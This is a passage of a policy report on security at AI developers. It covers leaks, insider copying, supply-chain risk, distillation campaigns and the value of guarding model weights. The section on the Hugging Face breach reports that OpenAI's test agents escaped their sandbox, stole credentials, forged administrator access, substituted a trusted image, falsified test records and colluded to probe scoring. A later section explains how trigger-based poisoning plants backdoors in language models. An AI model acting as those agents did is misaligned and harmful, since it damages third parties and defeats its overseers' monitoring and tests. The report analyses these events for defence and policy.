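Material can get out of an AI developer in several ways, which call for different defences. In a leak, someone who received the material legitimately makes it public. The developer can guard against this by choosing recipients carefully and marking each copy to trace the source. In insider copying, an employee takes material for private use or for another organization, so the developer has to monitor people with authorized access. In an intrusion, an outsider breaks in to take the material.

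The best-known leak involved LLaMA, a language model that Meta announced in February 2023. Meta gave the weights to researchers who applied for them, and about a week later someone posted them online for anyone to download. Meta could not take them back. That July, Meta itself published the weights of the next version, Llama 2.

In January 2024 a compressed copy of a model by the French developer Mistral appeared online. The company's chief executive said that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked the copy, and that the model was an old one.

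The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had stolen details of OpenAI's designs in early 2023 from an online forum where employees discussed their work. The hacker did not reach the systems where the company builds and stores its models. Executives told staff in April 2023 but did not tell the public or the FBI, because the hacker had taken no customer data and they believed he was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. Aschenbrenner, who still worked at OpenAI, then wrote to the board that the company was doing too little to keep foreign spies out.

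| Case | Type | What got out | Weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2022–2023 | Insider copying | Designs for chips, networks and data-centre software | No |
| OpenAI, early 2023 | Intrusion | Staff discussions of AI designs | No |
| Meta's LLaMA, March 2023 | Leak | The full model | Yes |
| Mistral, January 2024 | Leak | A compressed copy of an older model | Yes |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | Contractors' misuse of access | Use of Mythos Preview and other models | No |

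In both cases that involved weights, LLaMA and Mistral, the developer had already shared the weights with outsiders. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by an international group of experts, found that no theft of model weights had been publicly confirmed by December 2025. That finding is consistent with the table only if these two cases count as leaks rather than thefts.

### Rare or hidden?

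The lack of confirmed thefts could mean that nobody has stolen a frontier model's weights, or that developers have failed to detect thefts or chosen not to disclose them.

How much we can infer from the silence depends on how often thefts become public. If each theft has an independent chance q of becoming public, the chance that n thefts all stay hidden is (1 − q)ⁿ. If q is 50 per cent, five thefts would all stay hidden only about 3 per cent of the time, so the silence would be good evidence that there had not been five. If q is 10 per cent, they would all stay hidden 59 per cent of the time, so the silence would be weak evidence.

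Nobody knows q, but the known cases suggest that it is low for a careful thief. Google, one of the world's richest technology companies, missed Ding's uploads for nineteen months. It caught him because he uploaded more files from China and advertised his company on a stage in Beijing. Google might never have noticed someone who stopped in May 2023 and resigned quietly. The two sets of leaked weights became known because someone posted them on the internet, which an intelligence service would not do. A company may also choose not to disclose what it finds, as OpenAI did with its intrusion.

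There are also reasons to think that theft of weights is rare. The files are large, and only a limited number of people can access them. A rival can often get much of what it wants more cheaply and with less risk by reading papers, hiring researchers, downloading open-weight models or collecting a model's answers. Models became much more useful to spies and hackers only recently, so states may not have made stealing them a high priority until then.

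The public record shows that insiders can copy valuable documents, but it does not establish whether anyone has stolen a frontier model. Policymakers therefore cannot estimate the risk from past cases alone. They also have to consider how much harm a theft would do, and they could learn more if developers had to report intrusions.

Members of Congress can ask for such information. Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat whose California district covers part of Silicon Valley, raised the security of AI developers in letters dated 30 September 2026. Companies do not have to answer a letter from one member, but a committee can issue a subpoena.

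### Vetting staff and its costs

Developers could respond to the Ding case by investigating employees more closely. A background check when Google hired Ding would probably have found nothing, because he started copying files three years later and Rongshu's offer came after that. Repeated checks would have been more likely to find something. Under RAND's six-monthly screening, Ding would have been checked about three times during the nineteen months. A check for undisclosed outside jobs might have turned up Rongshu, whose chief executive was telling investors by April 2023 that Ding was its chief technology officer.

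Screening also throws suspicion on innocent people. Suppose a developer has 2,000 employees with sensitive access, two of them thieves, and uses screening that catches 90 per cent of thieves but wrongly flags 5 per cent of everyone else. It would flag about 100 innocent people and probably both thieves, so about 98 per cent of those flagged would be innocent. These numbers are invented, but the problem arises whenever thieves are rare.

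If the developer treats a foreign birthplace as a warning sign, most of the people wrongly flagged will be immigrants. American prosecutors have made a similar mistake. During the first Trump administration, the Justice Department's China Initiative led to a series of mostly failed prosecutions of academics of Chinese origin, as The Wire China recounts. Rights groups criticized the programme, and the Biden administration ended it in 2022. Ding claimed that prosecutors in his case had improperly kept people of Chinese descent off the jury, but the court rejected the claim, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*.

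Suspicion of Chinese researchers would harm American AI. MacroPolo, a think tank, estimated that in 2022 about as many of the top AI researchers at American institutions had earned their undergraduate degrees in China as in the United States. Those who feel unwelcome can leave and take their knowledge with them. In 1950 the US government withdrew the security clearance of Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist at the California Institute of Technology, because it suspected he was a communist. It deported him in 1955, and he went on to lead China's missile programme.

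Checks on conduct avoid some of this harm. Ding's hidden second jobs, large uploads to private accounts and use of a borrowed badge would be suspicious in any employee, wherever they were born, so an employer can apply the same checks to everyone with the same access. Foreign intelligence services can still put pressure on employees through relatives in their home country, and that risk depends partly on where someone comes from. A developer can reduce it by giving staff a safe way to report being approached.

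Developers have also recruited people from intelligence agencies. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the NSA, joined OpenAI's board in June 2024. Former intelligence officers know how foreign services find and recruit their targets, and few software companies have that knowledge. But these officers learned to vet staff in agencies that generally employ only citizens and can require a polygraph test. An AI company with researchers from dozens of countries can't copy that system, and American law generally forbids employers from rejecting people for their national origin.

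## The Hugging Face breach and attacks through the AI supply chain

Vetting employees does not protect a developer from a break-in at one of its suppliers, or from an AI intruder. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets for much of the AI industry. The agents were trying to pass a hacking test, and no spy or criminal directed them.

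### What the agents reached

OpenAI had turned off some of the usual safeguards to test its models' full ability to find and exploit software flaws. Agents running these models got out of the test environment and onto the internet, and between 11 and 13 July they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI's technical account reports that they also took credentials for several of Hugging Face's internal systems and downloaded four private code repositories. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, also took part.

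The breach had little effect on Hugging Face's customers. The company's later timeline, quoted by the security technologist Bruce Schneier in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), lists five customer datasets that the agents opened, all apparently connected with hacking tests. Hugging Face found no effect on any of its other public models, datasets or software packages.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied the agents' transcripts at OpenAI's offices for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of the researchers work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of these agents joined the attack.

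Hugging Face had inferred from its logs that the intruder wanted to steal the test's answers. Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked, because many had concluded that their tasks were impossible. Wijk's team had better evidence than Hugging Face because it could read the agents' written reasoning. But the team had only six days, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from its report. The team says it noted any removal that mattered to its conclusions. OpenAI had also asked the team to look only at events from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

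### Detection and repairs

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first. Its monitoring system uses a language model to sort security alerts, and a combination of alerts exposed the break-in, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company published the disclosure on 16 July, before it knew whose agents were responsible. When its staff tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, the models' safeguards blocked requests containing real attack commands. The staff instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

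OpenAI's own monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and the next day its staff linked the activity to Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they had missed several earlier warnings. On 27 June, for example, a security tool flagged unusual activity. Staff traced it to the hacking test but decided they did not need to stop the test.

OpenAI has since shut down the research model and moved its weights into restricted storage. It now isolates tests more strictly, limits internet access and controls access to weights more tightly. It also requires software to monitor the written reasoning of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol when they use tools in reinforcement learning or tests. If staff receive a severe alert and cannot confirm within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

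OpenAI says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. However, the company improved the monitoring after studying this incident, so the claim is weak evidence of how well the monitoring would catch a different incident.

Hugging Face closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. Most of the attack had happened over a weekend, and the company now sends serious alerts to a responder within minutes on any day.

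### A shared supplier exposes many developers

Hugging Face advised its users to replace their access tokens, the credentials their software uses to log in. OpenAI, one of those users, contacted Hugging Face on 17 July to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were involved.

Sharing a supplier makes it less likely that any developer is exposed in a given year, but more likely that all of them are exposed at once. Suppose ten developers each use a different supplier, and each supplier has an independent 5 per cent chance of a serious breach in a year. There is about a 40 per cent chance that at least one developer is exposed, but almost no chance that all ten are. If they all use one supplier with the same 5 per cent risk, there is a 5 per cent chance that a breach exposes all ten. The average number of exposed developers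 is the same in both cases, but a government worried about losing a national lead would find the shared supplier more alarming.

A large supplier can afford better security than ten small ones, which may lower the risk. It also attracts more attackers, because one break-in could give them access to many companies. Developers can limit the damage by keeping their own checked copies of what they download and by giving each supplier only the access it needs.

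They also need to hear about breaches quickly. In July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored and told Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials. This helped both companies realize they were probably investigating the same incident. The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked better sharing of threat and incident information as the second-highest priority in AI security.

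### The intruder may be the developer's own system

Security plans usually concern outsiders and disloyal staff. RAND's attacker classes, for instance, describe operations by people with budgets. The agents, however, had no foreign sponsor and started inside a developer's own research systems. They went from running code on one Hugging Face worker to controlling machines in several parts of its network in less than 13 hours, whereas RAND allows a crime syndicate several months for an operation.

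The case supports RAND's warning that AI could make skilled attacks much cheaper. It does not show that agents could steal well-guarded weights, because servers that process public datasets are much more exposed than systems built to SL3 or SL4.

Measures aimed at people do little against such an intruder. An agent has no employment history to check, and threatening foreign governments with sanctions would not affect it. Access limits and monitoring work against both people and software. Experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked research into AI systems that attack their own infrastructure fifth for cost-effectiveness.

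OpenAI had stronger safeguards on the models it sold than on those it tested internally. In tests after the incident, it found that ChatGPT's usual instructions and software could reduce the frequency of attacks on infrastructure more than 100-fold. The models' training was not a reliable safeguard. Some agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop others from moving private data, but over 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the shared message board during the attack quickly joined in.

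Schneier says that if the model had come from a Chinese company, the result would have been an international crisis. The damage would have been the same, but officials could have called it an attack by a rival state, which is the kind of declaration the Copenhagen School studies. He also asks why prosecutors have not charged OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. Intent may be one obstacle, since no person told the agents to attack Hugging Face.

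### From training data to customers

A developer depends on outsiders at every stage of making and running a model. The table gives one possible theft and one possible act of tampering for each stage.

| Stage | Outsiders involved | Theft | Tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data supply | Websites, publishers, labelling companies | A contractor copies private training examples | Someone plants harmful examples on pages that the developer will collect |
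| Software packages | Authors of outside code, hosts such as Hugging Face | A malicious package copies passwords from the machine that installs it | An intruder replaces a trusted package with an altered one |
| Training cluster | Cloud providers, makers of chips and servers | A cloud administrator copies a partly trained model | An intruder changes the training code or the saved weights |
| Evaluation | Testing firms, hosts of test questions | A tester leaks access to an unreleased model | Someone alters the results so that a dangerous model appears safe |
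| Deployment | Cloud platforms, companies that resell access | An intruder copies the weights from a server | An intruder swaps the model or turns off its safeguards |

OpenAI's agents attempted some of this tampering in July. In one of OpenAI's internal software stores, they substituted their own version of a trusted image, which is a program packaged with everything it needs to run. OpenAI found no evidence that any other job ran the agents' version. The agents also altered a private code repository at Hugging Face, but the change did not reach any released product.

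They also tampered with the test records. Wijk and colleagues found falsified records of agents' actions in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated, all on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two statements may concern different records. Tampering matters for security policy because OpenAI and Anthropic use capability tests to decide how much protection a model needs. A model that could hide what it had done in a test might receive too little protection.

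### Sabotage

A thief wants a working copy of a model and has a reason to leave the original undisturbed. A saboteur may want to delay a developer's work, make its model less reliable or plant a behaviour to use later, none of which requires a copy. A company trying to catch up would usually rather steal a rival's model than damage it, but a government that fears the model may prefer sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues base their theory of deterrence on this threat of sabotage.

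Many defences against theft do not stop sabotage. A bandwidth limit slows a thief who has to take terabytes out of a data centre, but a saboteur may need to send very little in. Sabotage can also happen far from the developer's buildings, for instance on a public website where the developer collects training text.

In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025), an experiment on how much poisoned text it takes to corrupt a model. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. In the main comparison, they trained each model on about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per weight, or 260 billion tokens for the largest.

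The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text. Each document contained an excerpt of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. They wanted the models to produce gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. They trained 72 models in total, including repeats and variations in the amount of clean text.

They tested each model with and without the trigger and measured the perplexity of its output, or how unpredictable the text was. A perplexity of 50 means each token was, on average, as hard to predict as a choice among 50 equally likely ones. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of every size, but with 100 the attack failed.

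Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1 per cent. For the largest model in this experiment, that would be about 155,000 documents of the same length, but 250 were enough, or 0.00016 per cent of its data. If larger models follow the same pattern, adding more clean text will not protect them.

Gibberish is fairly harmless and easy to measure in a model that has had no further training. Anthropic notes that earlier researchers found it harder to make a model write flawed code or ignore its safeguards on cue, so those attacks may need more documents. Nobody has shown that the finding holds for frontier models, which have far more than 13 billion weights.

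Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether the gibberish backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, they taught a model with 6.9 billion weights to switch from English to German after a trigger. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the effect.

Souly and colleagues did produce a more dangerous behaviour by poisoning fine-tuning data. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data, even when they increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. Developers often get fine-tuning data from contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate, although Souly and colleagues say the feasibility of this has been studied less than that of poisoning public websites. Anthropic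 left labelling companies to vet such contractors, so getting inside a labelling company may be easier than getting a job at the developer.

Anthropic argues that poisoning somewhat favours the defender, because the attacker has to choose the documents before the developer inspects the data and the finished model. This advantage depends on the developer recognizing a poisoned document. A filter can easily find a page of random tokens, but a page of plausible code with a subtle flaw looks like many legitimate pages.

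### Finding a tampered model

Preventing theft is difficult, but defenders know which files to guard and can watch the routes by which they might leave. Tampering is harder to detect because it leaves every file in place. The altered model can pass its usual tests, and nobody can spot a hidden behaviour by reading billions of weights.

A developer could search for the trigger, but testing every possible phrase is impractical. A vocabulary of 200,000 tokens allows 200,000³, or 8 × 10¹⁵, three-token phrases, and testing them all at a million per second would take about 250 years. Better search methods do not need to try every phrase, but Souly and colleagues list detection as a problem for future research.

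Finding changes made after training is easier. The developer can compute a hash of the finished weights, a short fingerprint that changes if even one number does, and later compare it with the hash of the current file. Comparing hashes does not help if someone poisoned the data before training, because the developer never had a clean version of the model to compare.

A signed build uses the same kind of fingerprint to protect software. An automated system assembles a program from approved code, computes its hash and signs the hash with a secret key. Other machines check the signature before running the program and reject the program if anything has changed. Developers can sign weights and datasets the same way. Such a check could have caught a substituted image like the one in OpenAI's software store, if every machine had enforced it.

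Provenance records add a history of each file, including where it came from and who changed it. They cannot show that a document is harmless, but if a developer later learns that someone poisoned a website, the developer can use the records to find every model trained on text from that site and withdraw or retrain it.

A signature shows only that the holder of the key approved a file. If a developer signs a poisoned model, it will pass the signature check, and an intruder who gets the key can sign anything. In July, OpenAI's agents obtained a signing key from one of the company's internal services and used it to forge administrator credentials. Developers can reduce this risk by keeping keys in tamper-resistant hardware and requiring two people to approve each release.

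## Distillation campaigns, open-weight models and the value of guarding weights

A developer can sign its weights and lock them in tamper-resistant hardware, but it still has to send customers the model's answers. A competitor can collect those answers in bulk and train its own model on them, which is called distillation. American developers and security agencies allege that Chinese companies have done this on a very large scale since late 2024. Several Chinese companies also publish their weights for anyone to download, and the best open-weight models are only a few months behind the frontier. This raises the question of what guarding weights achieves if rivals can come this close without stealing them.

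### How distillation works

Engineers call the stronger model the teacher and the model they are training the student. Distillation has four steps:

1. The distiller writes many prompts covering the skill it wants, such as fixing faulty software.
2. It sends the prompts to the teacher and saves the answers.
3. It discards bad answers, for instance code that fails its tests.
4. It trains the student to produce the saved answers when it gets the same prompts.

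In the simplest version of the last step, the distiller adjusts the student's weights θ to make this quantity as small as possible:

L(θ) = −(1/N) × Σ log P_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is a prompt, yᵢ is the teacher's answer to it, N is the number of prompts, and P_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ) is the probability that the student gives that answer. L falls as the student becomes more likely to give the teacher's answers. A developer that distils its own model can also use the probabilities the teacher assigned to every other possible next word, while an outsider usually gets only the finished text.

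Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) identifies the chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before its final answer, as a prime target for distillation. A student model trained on this reasoning can learn a reusable method as well as the result. Many developers therefore hide the full reasoning from customers.

A distiller can also use the teacher model to score answers that the student model generates itself. Reinforcement learning then makes the student more likely to produce high-scoring answers. The student may find solutions that the teacher would not have produced, so distillation does not strictly limit it to the teacher's level.

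| | Stealing the weights | Distilling from answers |
|---|---|---|
| Result | The complete model | An approximation, best at the skills the prompts covered |
| Further training | None | Needs a capable student model and enough chips to train it |
| Safeguards | Trained refusals come with the file but are easy to remove | The distiller decides which refusals to teach |
| Access | One successful copy | Often millions of requests over weeks or months |
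| Unreleased models | Within reach of a thief who gets inside | Out of reach until the distiller can send requests |
| Developer's remedy | None | Closing accounts stops further collection |

Distillation is ordinary practice when a developer owns the teacher model or has permission to use it. Companies routinely make small, cheap versions of their own large models this way.

### Anthropic's account of February 2026

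Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to get access anyway and collect more than 16 million exchanges.

| Company | Exchanges | What it sought, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, marking of answers, and replies to political questions that would satisfy Chinese censors |
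| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, computer vision, and agents that use tools |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding agents and the coordination of tools |

MiniMax accounts for about four fifths of the exchanges, and DeepSeek, the best known of the three companies, accounts for less than 1 per cent. These shares only roughly indicate what each company gained, because an exchange may be a one-line question or a long programming session.

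The data collected through distillation is small compared with a weights file. If the average answer were 1,000 words, or about six kilobytes, 16 million answers would total about 96 gigabytes, roughly a twentieth of the two terabytes that a model with a trillion weights takes up.

A single request to act as an expert data analyst looks harmless, so Anthropic looked for patterns across accounts, such as tens of thousands of variations on that request coming from hundreds of coordinated accounts. It then attributed the campaigns using network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, information from other companies. Anthropic says it traced the DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers and matched Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff.

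The evidence against MiniMax is the most detailed, because Anthropic detected that campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's launch.

Anthropic published its conclusions without the underlying logs, so outsiders cannot check the attributions. It also has a commercial interest in the matter and uses the campaigns to argue for export controls on chips. It claims that the apparent progress of these companies depends "in significant part" on American models, but the number of exchanges cannot establish this. Testing the claim would require training the same student model with and without Claude's answers and comparing the results.

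Anthropic later made larger accusations. RTVI's *Китай тайно использует американский ИИ для обучения своих нейросетей*, a Russian account of a Washington Post story, reports that Anthropic told US senators Alibaba's Qwen division had made 28.8 million requests from some 25,000 fake accounts. RTVI also describes a February 2025 study by Chinese researchers in which Qwen wrongly identified itself as Claude almost a third of the time in intensive tests. This suggests distillation, but a model could also learn to do this from Claude conversations that other people had posted online.

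In September 2026, Anthropic accused Moonshot and DeepSeek of secretly passing their customers' requests to Claude, according to the Ukrainian report *Афера десятилетия* by 24 Канал. The report cites more than 23 million such requests from Moonshot between May and July, and more than 12.1 million from DeepSeek in two weeks of July. The customers believed they were using a Chinese service. Their requests reportedly included surveillance footage from Chengdu, uploaded by a user linked to the Chinese military, and working access keys for a Russian defence ministry database. If the report is right, the Chinese companies obtained Claude's answers but exposed some of their customers' secrets to an American company.

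### The advisory of September 2026

In an April 2026 White House memo quoted in ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*, the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, described coordinated distillation campaigns using tens of thousands of proxy accounts. Lawfare, which covers law and national security, found the promised response underwhelming because it consisted largely of sharing information and exploring further measures.

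On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued a joint advisory naming six companies. The agencies allege that these companies extracted billions of tokens through millions of exchanges, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). In the advisory, the agencies do not accuse them of copying any weights.

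| Company | American models named | Alleged purpose |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok models | Training R1 and V3, including for legal work and agents |
| Moonshot AI | Many models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-4o | Training Kimi K2 and K3, including for software engineering and mathematics |
| Alibaba | Claude and GPT-5 | Better customer service and agents in Qwen |
| MiniMax | Claude and Gemini models, and the programming tool Claude Code | Training M2 |
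| StepFun | Claude and GPT-5 models | Better coding and agents in Step 4 |
| Z.AI | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | Chain-of-thought reasoning |

The companies allegedly spread requests across many accounts, cloud providers and resellers, and removed details that could identify the sender. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* adds that when a developer blocked one route, the traffic moved automatically to another. Companies also shared premium subscriptions among employees, which cost less than paying for each request.

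The agencies call distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' strategy, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. They also say DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for training V3 is misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. DeepSeek had already said in its technical report that the figure covered only the final training run.

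DeepSeek released the original V3 in December 2024, before most of the American models on its list existed. GPT-5, for example, came out in August 2025. Answers from GPT-5 could have improved later versions of V3, but they cannot explain why the original cost so little to train.

The advisory is more cautious about the Chinese state's role. It says the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", which doesn't imply that the government ordered them, and SecureWorld notes that the advisory presents no direct evidence of state direction.

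China's Ministry of Commerce called the accusations baseless the next day. It described distillation as a neutral method that companies everywhere use, and said that American developers had disclosed distilling Chinese models, according to National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation*. The ministry accused Washington of a double standard and of using security agencies to help private companies. Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026) reports that it also threatened countermeasures if the United States used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese firms.

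The advisory accepts that distillation is a normal method, so the ministry's defence of it does not address the allegations of false accounts and evaded restrictions. The comparison with American companies is also incomplete. DeepSeek, for instance, published R1 under a licence that allows anyone to distil it, while Anthropic does not offer its service in China.

### The resale market

Not all of this traffic comes from AI developers. Zilan Qian, a research associate at the Oxford China Policy Lab, describes a large grey market in China for American models. Resellers known as "transfer stations" forward customers' requests through foreign accounts, often for about a tenth of the official price. Their customers include students, professors, programmers and hobbyists. In *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence*, Feldman (2026) found about six such businesses in one Beijing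 office building.

Resellers can charge so little partly because they divide flat-rate subscriptions among many users. Some also appear to substitute cheaper models. Qian cites an audit of 17 resale services by researchers at the CISPA Helmholtz Center in Germany, in which a model sold as Gemini 2.5 scored 37 per cent on a medical test, compared with 83.82 per cent for Google's official service.

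The conversations may be worth more to resellers than the fees. Every prompt and answer passes through the reseller's server, and the log of a programmer's session can contain a real problem, several attempts and a working solution. Chinese developers say some resellers keep these logs and sell them as training data. Qian found collections of Claude's reasoning online with no clear source, but says no one has verified that resellers systematically sell the logs.

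If the trade in logs exists, a company could distil Claude without opening an account. It might also pay for Claude's answers and get a weaker model's, since the buyer of a log is no better able than a reseller's customer to tell which model wrote it.

The resale market also makes Anthropic's figures harder to interpret. Anthropic says one network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests, so the number of accounts reflects the reseller's other business as well as distillation. Qian argues that Anthropic and the White House misread the market by presenting such networks as tools built for a few laboratories.

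### Is it theft?

Whether distillation is legally theft depends on how the distiller got the model's outputs and what they contained. "Theft" suggests that the owner loses something, but a developer still has its model whether someone distills it or copies its weights, so the fact that it keeps the model does not settle the question.

Breach of contract is the easiest claim to make. American developers generally forbid customers from using a model's answers to build a competing model, and Anthropic says the three companies also broke its regional restrictions. But a laboratory that bought logs from a reseller may never have agreed to these terms, in which case they don't bind it. An American developer would also struggle to collect damages from a company in Beijing.

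Trade-secret law applies even to people who have no contract with the owner. But the information must be valuable because others do not know it, the owner must have taken reasonable steps to protect it, and the taker must have used improper means, such as deception. Prosecutors could show this for the confidential designs that Linwei Ding took from Google. It is harder to show for answers that a developer sells to millions of people, and American law does not treat reverse engineering by itself as improper.

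Developers can try to get around this difficulty by pointing to the model's reasoning, which they withhold from customers, or by arguing that a huge collection of answers is a secret even if each one is not. In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), a federal appeals court accepted a similar argument about millions of insurance quotes copied from a public website. Anyone could look up a single quote, but the court held that taking so many with an automated program might still be misappropriation.

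The developers face an awkward objection because they trained their own models on other people's work. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* notes that the companies now complaining have themselves been accused of using data without permission. Lichtenberg (2026) places the dispute in a long argument over where fraud ends and normal industry practice begins.

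In a 2025 case against Anthropic, a federal judge held that training Claude on books was fair use, but that building a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic then agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion. By the same reasoning, training a model on another model's answers could be acceptable even though obtaining them through thousands of false accounts was not. The developers' own conduct weakens their moral complaint, but it does not excuse the use of false accounts.

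"Unauthorized extraction" describes the allegations better than "theft" does. The choice of word also affects policy, because officials who describe a breach of a company's terms as theft by a hostile power can more easily justify sanctions or a role for the intelligence agencies. In the Copenhagen School's terms, they have securitized a commercial dispute by presenting it as a threat to national security. The extraction may still affect national security, because the resulting model can help a foreign military whether or not a court would call the method theft.

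### Why better weight security does not stop it

RAND's measures limit who can read the weights file and how much data can leave the systems that hold it. Distillation uses the answers that the model normally gives users. Even the sealed SL5 device that RAND proposes would have to release answers to serve customers, so a developer could reach SL5 and still lose much of a model's commercial value to distillation.

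Defences against distillation therefore focus on accounts and answers. The agencies ask developers to do three things, according to Manufacturing Business Technology's *CISA Releases Advisory on China-Based Attacks Targeting AI Companies*:

- Detect suspicious prompts, accounts and networks.
- Subtly change the answers they give to suspected distillers.
- Share information with other developers, cloud providers and resellers.

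Changing the answers is the most contentious of these measures. A developer might give less detailed reasoning or vary the style, which would make the answers less useful for training. The agencies advise developers to tell legitimate safety researchers about the changes but not the suspected distiller, who could switch accounts in response.

The Next Web objects that any customer mistaken for a distiller unknowingly pays for worse answers. A company running a large test of Claude may look much like a distiller. Resale networks make such mistakes more likely, because the students and programmers who share the accounts would also receive altered answers.

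Closing accounts makes distillation more expensive, but resellers can supply new ones. Anthropic has blocked nearly 700,000 accounts that used Claude in China, according to RTVI, and in April 2026 it began asking some users for photo identification and a live selfie. Qian reports that resellers responded by finding people abroad to complete the checks. She warns that a terrorist could use the same market to hide from a developer's monitoring. The market will probably be hard to dismantle, according to Lawfare.

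Just Security recommends that the government impose trade restrictions and sanctions on companies responsible for distillation campaigns, arguing that technical defences will not deter them. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* also considers industry defences insufficient and recommends export controls as part of the answer, because a distiller needs chips to train the student model. Penalties are more likely to work on a large company that wants foreign customers than on a small reseller that can close and reopen under another name.

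### What a few months are worth

Open-weight models raise a more basic doubt about guarding weights. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, put them about four months behind the frontier. In July the UK AI Security Institute estimated a lag of four to seven months on cyber tasks. The lag is the time between the first model to reach a given level of performance and the first open-weight model to match it. These estimates may understate the lag if developers of open-weight models concentrate on the skills that tests measure.

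A thief who steals a frontier model gets something that will soon have a free equivalent. If that equivalent appears L months after the model's release, a thief who steals the model s months after release has an advantage for only

L − s months

If open-weight models lag the frontier by four months, a thief who steals a model on the day of its release gains a four-month advantage, and one who steals it three months later gains one month. After four months, the thief could download an equivalent open-weight model instead. By this argument, a company should not spend hundreds of millions of dollars protecting a model that open-weight models will soon match.

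The argument works best for older models that the public can already use. It is weaker for unreleased ones. If the thief steals a model u months before its release, the advantage lasts

L + u months

A model that its developer tests or uses internally for six months before release would give the thief ten months instead of four. Developers do keep such models. OpenAI, for example, never meant to release the research model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in. Weight security matters most for models that only employees can use, because distillers cannot query them.

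A thief also escapes the developer's monitoring, which makes the months before an equally capable open-weight model appears more valuable. After that, anyone can remove the open model's refusals and run it unmonitored, so the thief no longer has an advantage. But a few months may be enough to break into many computer systems, and the later release does not undo that damage.

Defenders can also use the lag before criminals have a comparable model. If a new model is unusually good at finding software flaws, its developer can first give it to the companies that maintain important software, so that they can repair the flaws. A lag of four to seven months gives hospitals and power companies that long to install the repairs, but they would lose this time if the model's weights were stolen on the first day.

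The simple calculation also assumes that the advantage disappears when the open-weight model arrives, but a thief may have used the stolen model to do AI research in the meantime. Suppose it makes the thief's researchers m times as fast as they would otherwise be. In L months they gain

(m − 1) × L months

of extra research. With a four-month lag, a speed-up of 1.5 times gains them two months, and a speed-up of four times gains them a year. They can then use the improved model to work faster still. This is Aschenbrenner's fear, and if it is right, the length of the lag does not limit what the stolen model is worth. If AI speeds up research only modestly, or if a shortage of chips holds the thief back, the limit roughly holds.

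The value of stolen weights also depends on who steals them. A criminal group would compare the stolen model with the best one it could download or reach through a reseller. A Chinese agency might have access to a domestic model that its developer had not released, which would make an American model worth less to it than the published lag implies.

### Would the lag grow if distillation stopped?

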